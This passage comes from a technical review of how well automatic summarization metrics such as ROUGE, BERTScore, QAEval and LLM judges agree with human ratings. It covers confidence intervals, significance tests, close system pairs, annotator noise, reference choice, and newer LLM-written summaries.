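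A 95% interval should contain the true correlation 95% of the time, but the simulation checks it against the correlation in another small sample, which has an error of its own. If the errors in the two halves are about equally large and roughly normal, a correct interval would contain the second correlation only about 83% of the time, so 83% is a better target than 95%. By that standard, resampling both systems and articles is about right at the system level on TAC'08 but gives intervals that are too wide on SummEval and REALSumm, where resampling systems alone comes close to 83%. The intervals below are therefore best read as the range where a similar study, with new systems and new articles, would probably find its correlation. The true correlation may be known somewhat more precisely.

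The confidence interval for ROUGE-2's system-level τ is 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC'08 (58 systems) and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval (16 systems). Deutsch and colleagues calculate that the SummEval interval corresponds to ROUGE-2 putting 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order, so it could be nearly as good as a panel of experts or slightly worse than chance. They think the extremes are unlikely because most of the resampled correlations fall well inside the interval. They also cite an earlier estimate by Rankel and colleagues that ROUGE misordered about 37% of pairs among the best TAC systems of 2008 to 2011.

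The other metrics also have wide intervals, especially at the system level. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that a higher ROUGE score doesn't necessarily mean a better summarization model, and that researchers shouldn't abandon a model just because its ROUGE score hasn't improved.

### Testing whether one metric is better than another

Two metrics' correlations with human ratings can differ reliably even when their confidence intervals overlap, because both metrics score the same summaries. A set of systems that is hard to rank may lower both correlations without changing the difference between them. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using a permutation test to test that difference.

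On SummEval, the system-level Pearson correlation is 0.84 for BERTScore and 0.61 for ROUGE-1. The test puts both metrics on the same scale, then randomly swaps their scores for each of the 1,600 summaries, with probability one half, and recalculates both correlations. If it makes no difference which metric a score came from, the shuffled data should often produce a gap as large as 0.23. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger gap than the real one, and a small p-value counts as evidence that BERTScore is better.

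Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with a damaged version that uses only a random share of the candidate's words, to check how often several significance tests detect a difference that almost certainly exists. The permutation test detected it most often. At the system level, a bootstrap test and Williams' test, which is popular in research on translation metrics, almost never did. Williams' test loses power when correlations are low. On the German-to-English data from WMT 2019, where correlations average 0.9, it finds 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When the researchers shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found only three.

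Using Williams' test on REALSumm, Bhandari and colleagues found ROUGE-2 significantly better than every other metric on the abstractive systems and on all systems together, but no significant differences on the extractive systems. The test has low power, so the lack of significant differences there is weak evidence that the metrics perform equally well.

The permutation tests gave these results for Pearson correlations:

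- At the system level on TAC'08 and SummEval, QAEval and BERTScore were significantly better than several other metrics, but not than each other. QAEval beat more metrics than BERTScore did on TAC'08.
- At the summary level, BERTScore was significantly better than all the other metrics.
- On REALSumm, neither had a clear advantage. The ROUGE variants did well, and so did S3, a trained metric that uses ROUGE scores among its inputs.

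No other metric consistently beat all the versions of ROUGE. Most of these results stayed the same with Spearman or Kendall correlations, but QAEval no longer beat ROUGE-2 at the system level on TAC'08.

However, the permutation test may find system-level differences too easily. When it swaps about half of a system's scores between the two metrics, both shuffled metrics give that system nearly the same average, roughly halfway between the original two. Their correlations with the human ratings then hardly differ, so even a modest gap between the real metrics' correlations looks significant. Yet that gap could come from one or two systems that one metric happens to score inaccurately, and it might disappear with 16 other systems. The simulation with damaged ROUGE scores could not expose this problem because it measured only how often a test missed a real difference, not how often it reported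 a false one. Swapping all of a system's scores at once, an alternative Deutsch and colleagues also describe, would be a stricter test. Until someone runs it, the significant system-level results are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Scoring systems on the full test set

Researchers who publish a new summarization model usually report its average score on all 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set. Studies of metrics have instead averaged both the metric's scores and the human ratings over the 100 articles that people rated. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) proposes using all 11,490 articles for the metric while keeping the human ratings for the 100.

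Scoring systems on more articles makes a metric's ranking of them much steadier. Two rankings by the same metric, each based on 100 randomly drawn articles, typically agreed with a τ of only 0.6 to 0.8. With 11,490 articles per draw, τ was close to 1.

Scoring more articles narrowed the intervals for the correlation with human ratings by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm, averaged over the metrics. But these figures come from resampling only the articles. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled both articles and systems, as they had recommended a year earlier, the intervals narrowed by only 14% and 12%. Scoring more articles therefore gives a better estimate of how a metric ranks these 16 or 25 systems, but does little to show how it would rank others.

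It also doesn't make the metric more accurate. BERTScore's τ on SummEval is 0.77 with the full test set, compared with 0.75 before, while ROUGE-1's is 0.45 instead of 0.50. Wei and Jia, in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, explain why one shouldn't expect an improvement. They divide a metric's errors in ordering pairs of systems into three parts:

- bias, the errors that the metric would still make with unlimited articles;
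- variance, the effect of scoring only a limited number of articles;
- noise, the effect of errors in the human ranking.

Bias accounts for 33.8 percentage points of BERTScore's 33.0% error rate on SummEval, and variance and noise for −0.4 each. Variance's contribution can be negative because a metric that would order a pair of systems wrongly on a large enough sample sometimes orders them correctly by chance on a small one. Wei and Jia used up to eleven references per article and averaged the experts' four grades, so the bias may be smaller in the set-up where BERTScore reached 0.75. They did not test QAEval, which gains more from extra articles than BERTScore does, at least on REALSumm.

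### Systems with similar scores

A standard system-level correlation includes many pairs of systems that are easy to rank. The REALSumm systems form groups of low, medium and high ROUGE scores, about five points apart, and a metric gets credit for correctly ordering each pair drawn from different groups. Researchers rarely need a metric to rank such different systems. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed 23 summarization papers from 2020 and 2021 and found that the best model beat the runner-up by an average of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points. The gaps ranged from 0.12 to 1.28, and 12 of the 23 were below half a point.

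Kendall's τ was recalculated using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. If ties are ignored, the share of pairs that a metric ranks in the opposite order from human ratings is (1 − τ)/2.

| Metric and dataset | Close pairs | τ, all pairs | τ, close pairs | Wrong, all pairs | Wrong, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | Less than 0.5 points apart | 0.45 | 0.08 | 28% | 46% |
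| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | Less than 0.5 points apart | 0.73 | 0.00 | 14% | 50% |
| BERTScore, SummEval | Closest 20%, up to about 0.2 points apart | 0.77 | 0.42 | 12% | 29% |

For a typical published improvement, ROUGE-1 is little or no better than guessing which system people would prefer. BERTScore does better than guessing but is wrong more than twice as often as it is across all pairs of systems. Deutsch and colleagues plot the same calculation for QAEval and describe both metrics' correlations on similar systems as "much worse" than the standard ones. When two systems' scores are far apart, all three metrics agree with the human ratings almost perfectly.

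The closest 20% of SummEval pairs number only 24, so BERTScore's τ of 0.42 means that it ordered 17 correctly and 7 incorrectly, while ROUGE-1's 0.08 means 13 correct and 11 incorrect. Guessing would get at least 17 right about 3% of the time if the pairs were independent, and more often in practice because they share systems. The results don't show that BERTScore is better than ROUGE-1 on close pairs, since each metric has its own set of close pairs and the difference is only four correct answers.

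Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of pairs makes a definite conclusion difficult. The human ratings may also not be accurate enough to show which of two similar systems is better, in which case even a perfect metric would have a low τ. They find the moderate correlations over all pairs encouraging. Many of the small improvements that researchers report may not be real, but if scores keep rising over the years, summaries are probably getting better.

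Human judges also have trouble comparing similar systems. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared judgments of long answers to research questions from six systems, several of them similar in quality. People agreed substantially more with each other and with automatic evaluators when the comparison included only three systems of clearly different quality. It would therefore be fairer to measure BERTScore on close pairs against a second panel of judges than against perfect agreement. Neither SummEval nor REALSumm provides data on how well a second panel does on similar systems.

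In an earlier experiment, Bhandari and colleagues selected the systems by human score instead, keeping only the best few. As the number of systems fell, the metrics' correlations fell on TAC'08 and on the full set of REALSumm systems, and some became negative. But ROUGE-2 stayed accurate among the best abstractive systems on REALSumm, and the ROUGE variants improved among the best extractive ones. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test these changes for significance because there were so few systems.

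Small numbers of systems are still a problem in newer work. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), the character-matching metric chrF had a τ of 0.67 with human rankings under one test condition and 0.89 under another. With nine systems, those values mean that chrF ranked six pairs differently from humans in the first condition and two in the second. For some metrics that use no reference, the nine systems' average scores spanned only 3% to 6% of the scale, so small fluctuations in the scores could change the ranking.

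### Noise in the human ratings

The human rankings are also unstable. Deutsch and colleagues ranked the systems twice by human rating, each time drawing 100 of the rated articles at random and allowing repeats. The two rankings agreed with a τ of about 0.8 to 0.85, so about 9 to 12 of the 120 pairs of systems on SummEval changed order.

QAEval and BERTScore disagree with the SummEval relevance ratings on 14 and 15 pairs, which is not many more. This doesn't show that they are nearly as good as the experts, because two noisy rankings differ from each other more than either differs from the true ranking. A perfect metric would therefore reach a τ above 0.85. Wei and Jia estimate that the true ranking would disagree with the experts' average grades on 4.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.91. Metrics therefore have less room to improve on SummEval than a comparison with a τ of 1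 suggests, and differences of one or two pairs between good metrics mean very little.

The ratings also depend on who gives them, which is a more basic problem. SummEval's crowd workers and experts disagreed almost completely despite following the same instructions. Fabbri and colleagues give examples from summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. One summary has factual errors, such as saying the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd workers gave it 3.4. Another is accurate but repeats itself ("caught on camera camera camera"). The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently treating the repetition as partly a factual error.

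The crowd workers generally gave a summary similar grades on all four qualities, which suggests that they judged overall quality rather than each quality separately. This is a good reason to prefer the experts' ratings, but relying on them means that SummEval's correlations depend on the opinions of three people.

Deutsch and colleagues expect that training annotators to be more consistent would be a more practical way to stabilize the human rankings than rating many more summaries. Wei and Jia's figures suggest the opposite for SummEval. Disagreement about the same summary accounts for only about 17% of the variance in the experts' grades, compared with 41% for the crowd workers, and the rest comes from real differences in quality between summaries. Even a perfectly consistent expert would therefore need about five sixths as many ratings to estimate a system's average equally well. The second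 round of grading probably makes the experts look more consistent than they are, but most of the uncertainty about a system's average still comes from having only 100 articles.

Collecting enough ratings to separate similar systems would be expensive. For translation, Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from a perfectly consistent annotator. The top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT 2019 were less than three points apart.

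The usual formula for comparing two averages gives a similar picture for SummEval:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 1.645)^2}{d^2}$$

Here n is the number of summaries to rate per system, σ is the standard deviation of summary quality, and d is the true difference between the two systems. The constants set the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and the risk of missing a real one at 5% each. With Wei and Jia's estimate of 0.655 for σ, detecting a difference of 0.1 on the five-point scale requires about 1,100 summaries per system, eleven times as many as SummEval has. The four highest average relevance grades in SummEval lie between 4.23 and 4.27, and detecting a difference of 0.04 would take about 7,000 summaries per system.

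These numbers are somewhat too high for SummEval because all the systems summarized the same articles. If one article is harder than another for every system, comparing the systems article by article cancels out that difference. Still, the order of SummEval's best systems is largely due to chance, so a metric that ranks them differently isn't necessarily wrong.

A biased metric can be more reliable than a small number of human ratings. The average human rating is unbiased but varies a lot from sample to sample, while a metric's average varies little. Wei and Jia's results support trusting a metric over a small human evaluation for translation, but not for summaries. In translation, they found BERTScore about as accurate as 600 human judgments per system at deciding which of two systems is better. On SummEval, a summarization dataset, no metric they tested came close to the experts, however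 few expert judgments they used.

### Metrics among high-scoring summaries

Peyrard (2019) raised a related concern in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*. The summaries in the TAC data are mostly worse than those of later systems, and a metric that agrees with people on average summaries may not agree with them on good ones. There were no human ratings of better summaries to test this, so Peyrard checked instead whether the metrics agreed with one another.

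Peyrard used a search algorithm to assemble summaries that score highly on each of five metrics, none of them BERTScore or QAEval. This produced about 160,000 summaries of the TAC'08 and TAC'09 topics, ranging from random to nearly optimal. Peyrard then kept those that beat LexRank, a common baseline system, on at least one metric. The correlation (τ) between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the original TAC summaries but −0.19 on the high-scoring ones. For ROUGE-2 and JS-2, it fell from 0.89 to 0.28. Metrics that disagree this much with each other cannot all agree well with human ratings.

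Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment with BERTScore included and explained the results differently. They divided each document's summaries into thirds by average score. The table shows Kendall's τ between BERTScore and ROUGE-2.

| Summaries | TAC | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Lowest third of the score range | 0.24 | 0.32 |
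| Middle third | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Highest third | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Agreement between metrics is low in every third and is not lowest in the top third, so Bhandari and colleagues conclude that metrics disagree about any summaries of similar quality. Peyrard had considered and rejected this explanation because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the range of scores, while the original TAC summaries covered 35%.

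The way each study selected its summaries probably explains part of the disagreement. Peyrard's high-scoring set includes any summary that beats the baseline on at least one metric. A summary with a poor ROUGE-2 score can be in the set only if it scored well on another metric, and this selection rule alone creates a negative relationship between the metrics. Sorting by average score has a similar effect, since two summaries with the same average can differ only if one is better on some metrics and worse on others. Both experiments therefore exaggerate how much metrics disagree about good summaries, and neither shows which metric is right.

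Bhandari and colleagues found that BERTScore and ROUGE-2 agree less when the reference uses more words that aren't in the source article. They therefore advise caution when using metrics on datasets such as XSum.

### Newer methods for ties and small differences

Research on translation metrics has since developed better ways to handle outputs of nearly equal quality. One problem is that Kendall's τ gives a metric no credit for correctly predicting a tie. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that human raters at WMT 2022 gave the same score to as many as 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence, mostly because neither translation had any errors.

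In their example, people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about one of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, inventing a difference for all six tied pairs. The usual version of τ that corrects for ties rates the two metrics almost equally, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues instead propose the share of pairs for which the metric gives either the right order or a correct tie:

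$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Here C is the number of pairs in the right order and $T_{hm}$ is the number tied in both the human ratings and the metric's scores. The first metric scores 0.93 and the second 0.60. BERTScore almost never gives two different texts the same score, so a fair comparison also needs a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. The method chooses the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

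Correcting for ties this way could change the summary-level results on SummEval and REALSumm, where many summaries of the same article have equal human scores. It would hardly affect system-level results, because two systems rarely have the same average score over 100 articles.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) goes further and correlates the differences between scores, so the size of a difference counts as well as its direction. Ranking two translations in the wrong order then lowers a metric's correlation only slightly if people consider them nearly equal, but missing a large difference lowers it much more.

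*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes combining metrics with human ratings. For example, people might rate two systems' outputs for 100 articles, while a metric scores their outputs for 10,000. The average difference between the systems' metric scores on the larger set gives a precise but biased estimate of how much better one system is. Comparing the metric with the human ratings on the 100 articles shows how far off it is. Subtracting that error gives an unbiased estimate that is usually more precise than one from the human ratings alone.

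How much a metric can reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare two systems depends on r, the correlation across articles between the metric's score differences and the human score differences for those systems. When many more articles have metric scores than human ratings, the reduction is about r², so an r of 0.5 would save about a quarter of the ratings. BERTScore's summary-level correlation of 0.37 on SummEval is a different quantity, but an r of that size would save about 14%.

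Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT translation datasets, not on summaries. Its advantage for comparing similar summarization systems is that the metric would not have to rank them correctly by itself. However, BERTScore and QAEval correlate so weakly with single ratings that the savings would probably be small.

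## Summaries by large language models, and texts other than English news

SummEval and REALSumm contain summaries by systems from about 2017 to 2020, most of them trained to imitate the CNN/DailyMail highlights. Researchers now mostly need to score summaries by large language models, which can summarize without such training. A metric that agrees well with human ratings on the older systems may not do so on the newer ones, especially where a new summary is better than its reference.

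### Readers and metrics disagree about GPT-3

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared GPT-3, given only a description of the task, with models fine-tuned on large summarization datasets. Readers compared summaries of news articles from 2022 and overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's. On 500 older test articles from each dataset, GPT-3 scored below the best fine-tuned model on ROUGE, BERTScore and QAEval.

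The readers' ratings and the metrics' scores cover different articles, so the study doesn't give a correlation between them for the same summaries. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) come closer to a direct comparison in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They had crowd workers rate GPT-3's and three other models' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 in three ways: without seeing the article, with the article, and by similarity to the reference. They also measured what share of the reference's facts each summary contained.

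| Summaries by | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Similarity to the reference | Share of the reference's facts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| BRIO (fine-tuned) | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 (trained on many language tasks) | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

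Workers gave GPT-3 the highest rating of the five when they judged summaries against the article, but the lowest of the four models when they judged them against the reference. The metrics, which also compare summaries with the reference, ranked GPT-3 last too. Its low scores accurately measured similarity to the reference, but similarity to these references was a poor guide to what readers wanted.

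The readers' preference also reflects more than content. Across 12 fine-tuned systems, ratings made with the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings made without it and at 0.88 with summary length. In a smaller check on four workers, a worker's rating without the article predicted the same worker's rating with it better (0.40) than the other workers' ratings did (0.19). Liu and colleagues therefore warn that workers may be rewarding a general style they like. Style might explain GPT-3's lead, but length alone can't, since BART's summaries are just as long.

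### Why a better summary can score lower

Suppose an article reports that a council has approved a €40 million tram line, which will open in 2027, and that some residents objected. The reference summary is "The council approved a tram line. A residents' group had gathered 2,000 signatures." One candidate summary is "The council approved a tram line although a residents' group had gathered 2,000 signatures." The other is "The council approved a €40 million tram line, which will open in 2027."

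QAEval would generate four questions, with the council, the tram line, the residents' group and the signatures as the answers. All four can be answered from the first candidate but only two from the second, so the second scores at most 0.5. The second candidate gives the cost and the opening date, which many readers would rather know, but it gets no credit for them because they aren't in the reference. BERTScore would also rank the second candidate lower. Its recall falls because "signatures" has no close match in the candidate, and its precision falls because "€40 million" and "2027" have no close match in the reference.

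A copy of the reference gets the highest possible score on BERTScore, and on QAEval if the answering model makes no mistakes. When readers rate the references at 2.94 and the candidates between 3.24 and 3.76, a system can raise its score by producing summaries more like the references, which readers consider worse. The metrics worked better on older systems partly because those systems were built to reproduce the references.

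Better references would reduce the problem. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues conclude in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that poor references led earlier studies to underestimate how well people summarize. According to Oliva and colleagues, in that study, replacing the original references with summaries by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness ratings. But even a good reference reflects only one person's selection of facts, so a candidate with a different, equally good selection can still score low.

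### RoSE, a larger set of rated summaries

Liu and colleagues introduced RoSE (Robust Summarization Evaluation), a benchmark in which people check whether summaries contain facts from the reference. It uses 500 test documents each from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the chat-dialogue dataset SAMSum, compared with 100 in SummEval and REALSumm. The summaries come from recent pre-trained models, 12 for CNN/DailyMail and eight for each of the other two datasets.

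The method closely follows REALSumm's, with three crowd workers for each summary. Liu and colleagues call the facts in the reference atomic content units (ACUs), and a summary's ACU score is the share of them that it contains. Agreement between workers, measured by alpha, was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for REALSumm.

The table shows Kendall's τ between the metrics and the ACU scores. Like the ACU score, the versions of ROUGE and BERTScore used here measure recall.

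| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, systems | XSum, systems | SAMSum, systems | CNN/DailyMail, summaries | XSum, summaries | SAMSum, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| QAEval | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

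These results resemble REALSumm's. On CNN/DailyMail, QAEval ranks systems about as well as ROUGE but is worse at scoring single summaries. BERTScore matches ROUGE on single summaries but is clearly worse at ranking systems. Of the 66 pairs of systems, BERTScore orders 16 wrongly, QAEval 5 and ROUGE-L 4.

Because the comparison uses 500 articles, BERTScore's mistakes here probably reflect a consistent bias for or against particular systems. Some involve systems that are not close in quality. Liu and colleagues sorted the pairs of systems into six groups by the difference in ACU score. In the group with the third-largest differences, BERTScore got five of the 11 pairs wrong, while the three versions of ROUGE made no mistakes.

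QAEval does worst on XSum, where it orders eight of 28 pairs of systems wrongly. Short references probably don't explain this. XSum's references have fewer than five ACUs each and so allow few questions, but SAMSum's have equally few, and QAEval gets only one pair wrong there. Liu and colleagues suggest that XSum's references have a more complex structure, which would lower the correlations of all the metrics. With eight systems, a difference of a few pairs could also be due to chance.

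Agreement also depends on what people rate. The next table shows system-level τ for the 12 CNN/DailyMail systems, this time with F1 for ROUGE and BERTScore. The last row is the ACU score with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference.

| Human rating | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | QAEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| With the article | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.52 |
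| Similarity to the reference | 0.84 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| ACU score with length penalty | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

QAEval agrees moderately with what readers liked and not at all with similarity to the reference, even though it takes all its questions from the reference. The most likely explanation is that QAEval measures only recall, which favours longer summaries, and readers also liked longer summaries. Lite3Pyramid, an automated version of the lightweight Pyramid method that also measures recall, shows the same pattern. These figures are therefore weak evidence that QAEval measures what readers value. Length probably doesn't explain QAEval's good result on SummEval, because length had a τ of only 0.16 with relevance there.

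### How much the choice of references matters

*References Matter* (2025) tests how far metrics depend on who wrote the reference. It uses three datasets with several human summaries per document:

- SummEval, with all 11 references for each article.
- GUMSum, with 48 documents from 12 genres and five references each.
- DUC 2004, with 489 news documents, most with four references of at most 75 characters.

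The researchers collected summaries of all these documents from the language models Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. For SummEval they also used the summaries by the 16 older systems. They tested BERTScore, ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BLEURT, but not QAEval.

They first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document. If the metrics measured quality, these scores should be high, but the average ROUGE-L on SummEval was only 28.5 out of 100. For a typical SummEval article, ROUGE-1 differed by about 35 points between the best and worst human summaries, but by less than 20 points between the systems' summaries. A summary's score can therefore depend more on whose summary serves as the reference than on which system wrote it.

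Next they measured how much the choice of reference changes the ranking of systems. For each document they drew one reference at random, scored all the systems against it, and ranked the systems by average score. They repeated this 100 times and calculated Kendall's τ between every pair of rankings. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Metric | SummEval, 16 older systems | SummEval, 4 language models | GUMSum, 4 language models | DUC 2004, 4 language models |
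|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the 16 older systems, BERTScore is more stable than ROUGE, but a τ of 0.68 still means that two rankings based on different references disagree on about 19 of the 120 pairs of systems. BERTScore's best result on SummEval, with 15 wrong pairs, used only the original highlights as references. The result might have been noticeably better or worse with summaries written by other people.

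BERTScore's rankings of the four language models on GUMSum are nearly random. With all five references, the models' average BERTScores lie between 90.17 and 90.40, so a tiny change can reverse the order of two models. On DUC 2004 the range is six times as wide, from 89.87 to 91.27, and the rankings are much more stable. *References Matter* attributes this stability to the strict length limit. Four models form only six pairs, so none of the results for language models are precise.

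Adding references generally makes the rankings more stable. When ROUGE uses a summary's highest score across the references, it needs five to ten references on SummEval to be as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging the scores works better, and averaged ROUGE-L is more stable than BERTScore when there are more than three references, although BERTScore still uses only the highest score. For datasets with a single reference, the researchers recommend metrics based on language models.

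A metric can give stable rankings without being accurate. For example, one that ranked systems by the length of their summaries would give the same ranking with any reference. The researchers therefore also compared the scores with human ratings, using the experts' grades for SummEval and new ratings for GUMSum. For each GUMSum document, three master's students in computational linguistics rated the four models' summaries and the five human ones on the same four qualities as in SummEval.

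On the older SummEval systems, correlations for single summaries rose steadily with the number of references. BERTScore had the highest correlation on every quality except consistency, where METEOR and averaged ROUGE did better. The best metric also depended on the number of references. BLEURT was worse than ROUGE with one reference but better with more. System-level correlations were higher and mostly rose too, but many were weak to moderate with only one or a few references.

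On GUMSum, all the correlations were weak or close to zero, and adding references had no effect or lowered them slightly. The researchers connect this with Peyrard's concern that metrics agree less with people on better summaries. Poor references are an unlikely cause, because the students gave the human summaries an average of 4.22 for relevance, within the models' range of 4.07 to 4.26.

That narrow range suggests a simpler reason, which is that the four models are almost equally good and even small inconsistencies in the ratings could hide any agreement. The correlation for each document is also calculated from only four summaries. GUMSum differs from SummEval in genre and uses single-sentence summaries, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of language models. It does show that the agreement with human ratings on SummEval may not hold when several good models are compared.

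With the ten crowd-written summaries as references, the n-gram metrics scored the CNN/DailyMail highlights below every system's output in all but one case, while BERTScore scored them about level with the language models' output. Both results confirm that the highlights differ from what people write when asked for a summary, though neither is a human judgment of quality.

### Other languages and other kinds of text

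BERTScore can work in languages other than English if its embedding model covers them. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages* (2021), Koto, Lau and Baldwin tested metrics on summaries in eight languages and found that BERTScore with multilingual BERT did well. QAEval is harder to adapt because this requires replacing its parser, question generator and answering model, which are all for English.

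**Opinion summaries** are a more difficult test because they condense many customer reviews, which often contradict one another. Shen and Wan (2023), in *OpinSummEval*, had two annotators rate summaries by 14 systems for 100 sets of eight Yelp reviews. They tested BERTScore and three question-answering metrics, but not QAEval. The table gives Kendall's τ with two of the four ratings, aspect relevance (whether a summary covers the main topics of the reviews) and sentiment consistency (whether it reports the reviewers' opinions correctly).

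| Metric | Aspect relevance, systems | Aspect relevance, summaries | Sentiment consistency, systems | Sentiment consistency, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| QuestEval | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| SummaQA (confidence version) | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| BARTScore, from the reviews | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

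BERTScore does better than ROUGE-1, but its recall still puts about 40% of system pairs in the wrong order on aspect relevance. The last three metrics do much better, and all of them compare the summary with the reviews instead of with a reference summary. BARTScore, for example, measures the probability that BART assigns to the summary, given the reviews.

Shen and Wan give an example of a candidate that contradicts its reference but still gets a relatively high score. The reference says a restaurant has gone downhill and advises readers to avoid the gyros. The candidate praises the restaurant and describes the gyro meat as fresh. Its ROUGE-1 is 34.5, above the average of 27.1 for the system that produced it, because both texts discuss the same food.

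The disagreement over GPT-3 recurs here, this time on the same test set. Annotators gave GPT-3.5 the highest average rating on all four qualities, but its ROUGE-1 score ranks 12th of the 14 systems. COOP, a model designed for opinion summaries, has the highest ROUGE-1 score, and ten systems score higher than GPT-3.5 by several tenths of a point or more.

BERTScore does better on **plain-language medical text**. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the general public. The task is closer to translation than to summarization, because a system rewrites each sentence and should keep most of its content. In 2023, the organizers collected four human versions of each of 400 abstracts as references, and science writers rated the systems' output for 40 of those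 abstracts.

N-gram metrics mostly correlated poorly with the ratings of both simplicity and accuracy, while BERTScore correlated much better. The organizers did not test QAEval. In the first round of ratings, ROUGE-L put seven of the 21 pairs of systems in the wrong order. The system with the highest human rating, a language model that was only given instructions, came fifth of seven on ROUGE-L. For the next competition, the organizers decided not to write new references and spent the money on more human ratings.

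**Code summaries**, which describe in words what program code does, add little evidence about either metric. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) finds that most studies in this area still use overlap metrics, which may miss differences in meaning. The popularity of overlap metrics does not show whether BERTScore or QAEval would agree better with programmers' judgments.

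### Language models as judges

The main alternative to both metrics is now to have a language model grade the text. The model can use the source document, so it doesn't need a reference and can reward well-chosen facts that the reference left out. Its agreement with human ratings varies greatly between datasets.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on RoSE using G-Eval, a method that gives the model written criteria and steps for grading, and asked for a recall score to match the ACUs. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's τ for ranking systems was 0.78, higher than BERTScore's 0.52 but lower than QAEval's 0.85. On single summaries, its τ was 0.27, lower than both BERTScore's 0.45 and QAEval's 0.36. The same method with GPT-3.5 reached only 0.41 for systems and 0.16 for single summaries.

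Language models used as judges do much better on opinion summaries, where the human ratings don't depend on a reference. Scores from ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, had a τ of 0.56 with human ratings of aspect relevance at the system level and 0.30 at the summary level, compared with 0.19 and 0.20 for BERTScore's recall.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. On SummEval's relevance ratings, the judges' system-level τ ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, while BERTScore reached 0.27 and ROUGE-1 0.20. These figures overstate the judges' advantage because Nguyen and colleagues evaluated summaries without references, so BERTScore presumably compared each summary with the whole article, a task it was not designed for. With a reference, BERTScore has reached 0.75 and QAEval 0.77 on the same ratings. The best of the three judges scored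 higher than both, but the other two scored lower.

Taking a majority vote of the three judges gave a τ of 0.76, lower than the best single judge. On other datasets the results were mixed:

- On summaries of Reddit posts, the three judges had a τ of 0.22 to 0.36 with ratings of coverage, and BERTScore had 0.35.
- On patents, the judges reached 0.74 to 0.95 for coverage and BERTScore 0.32, but there were only six systems.
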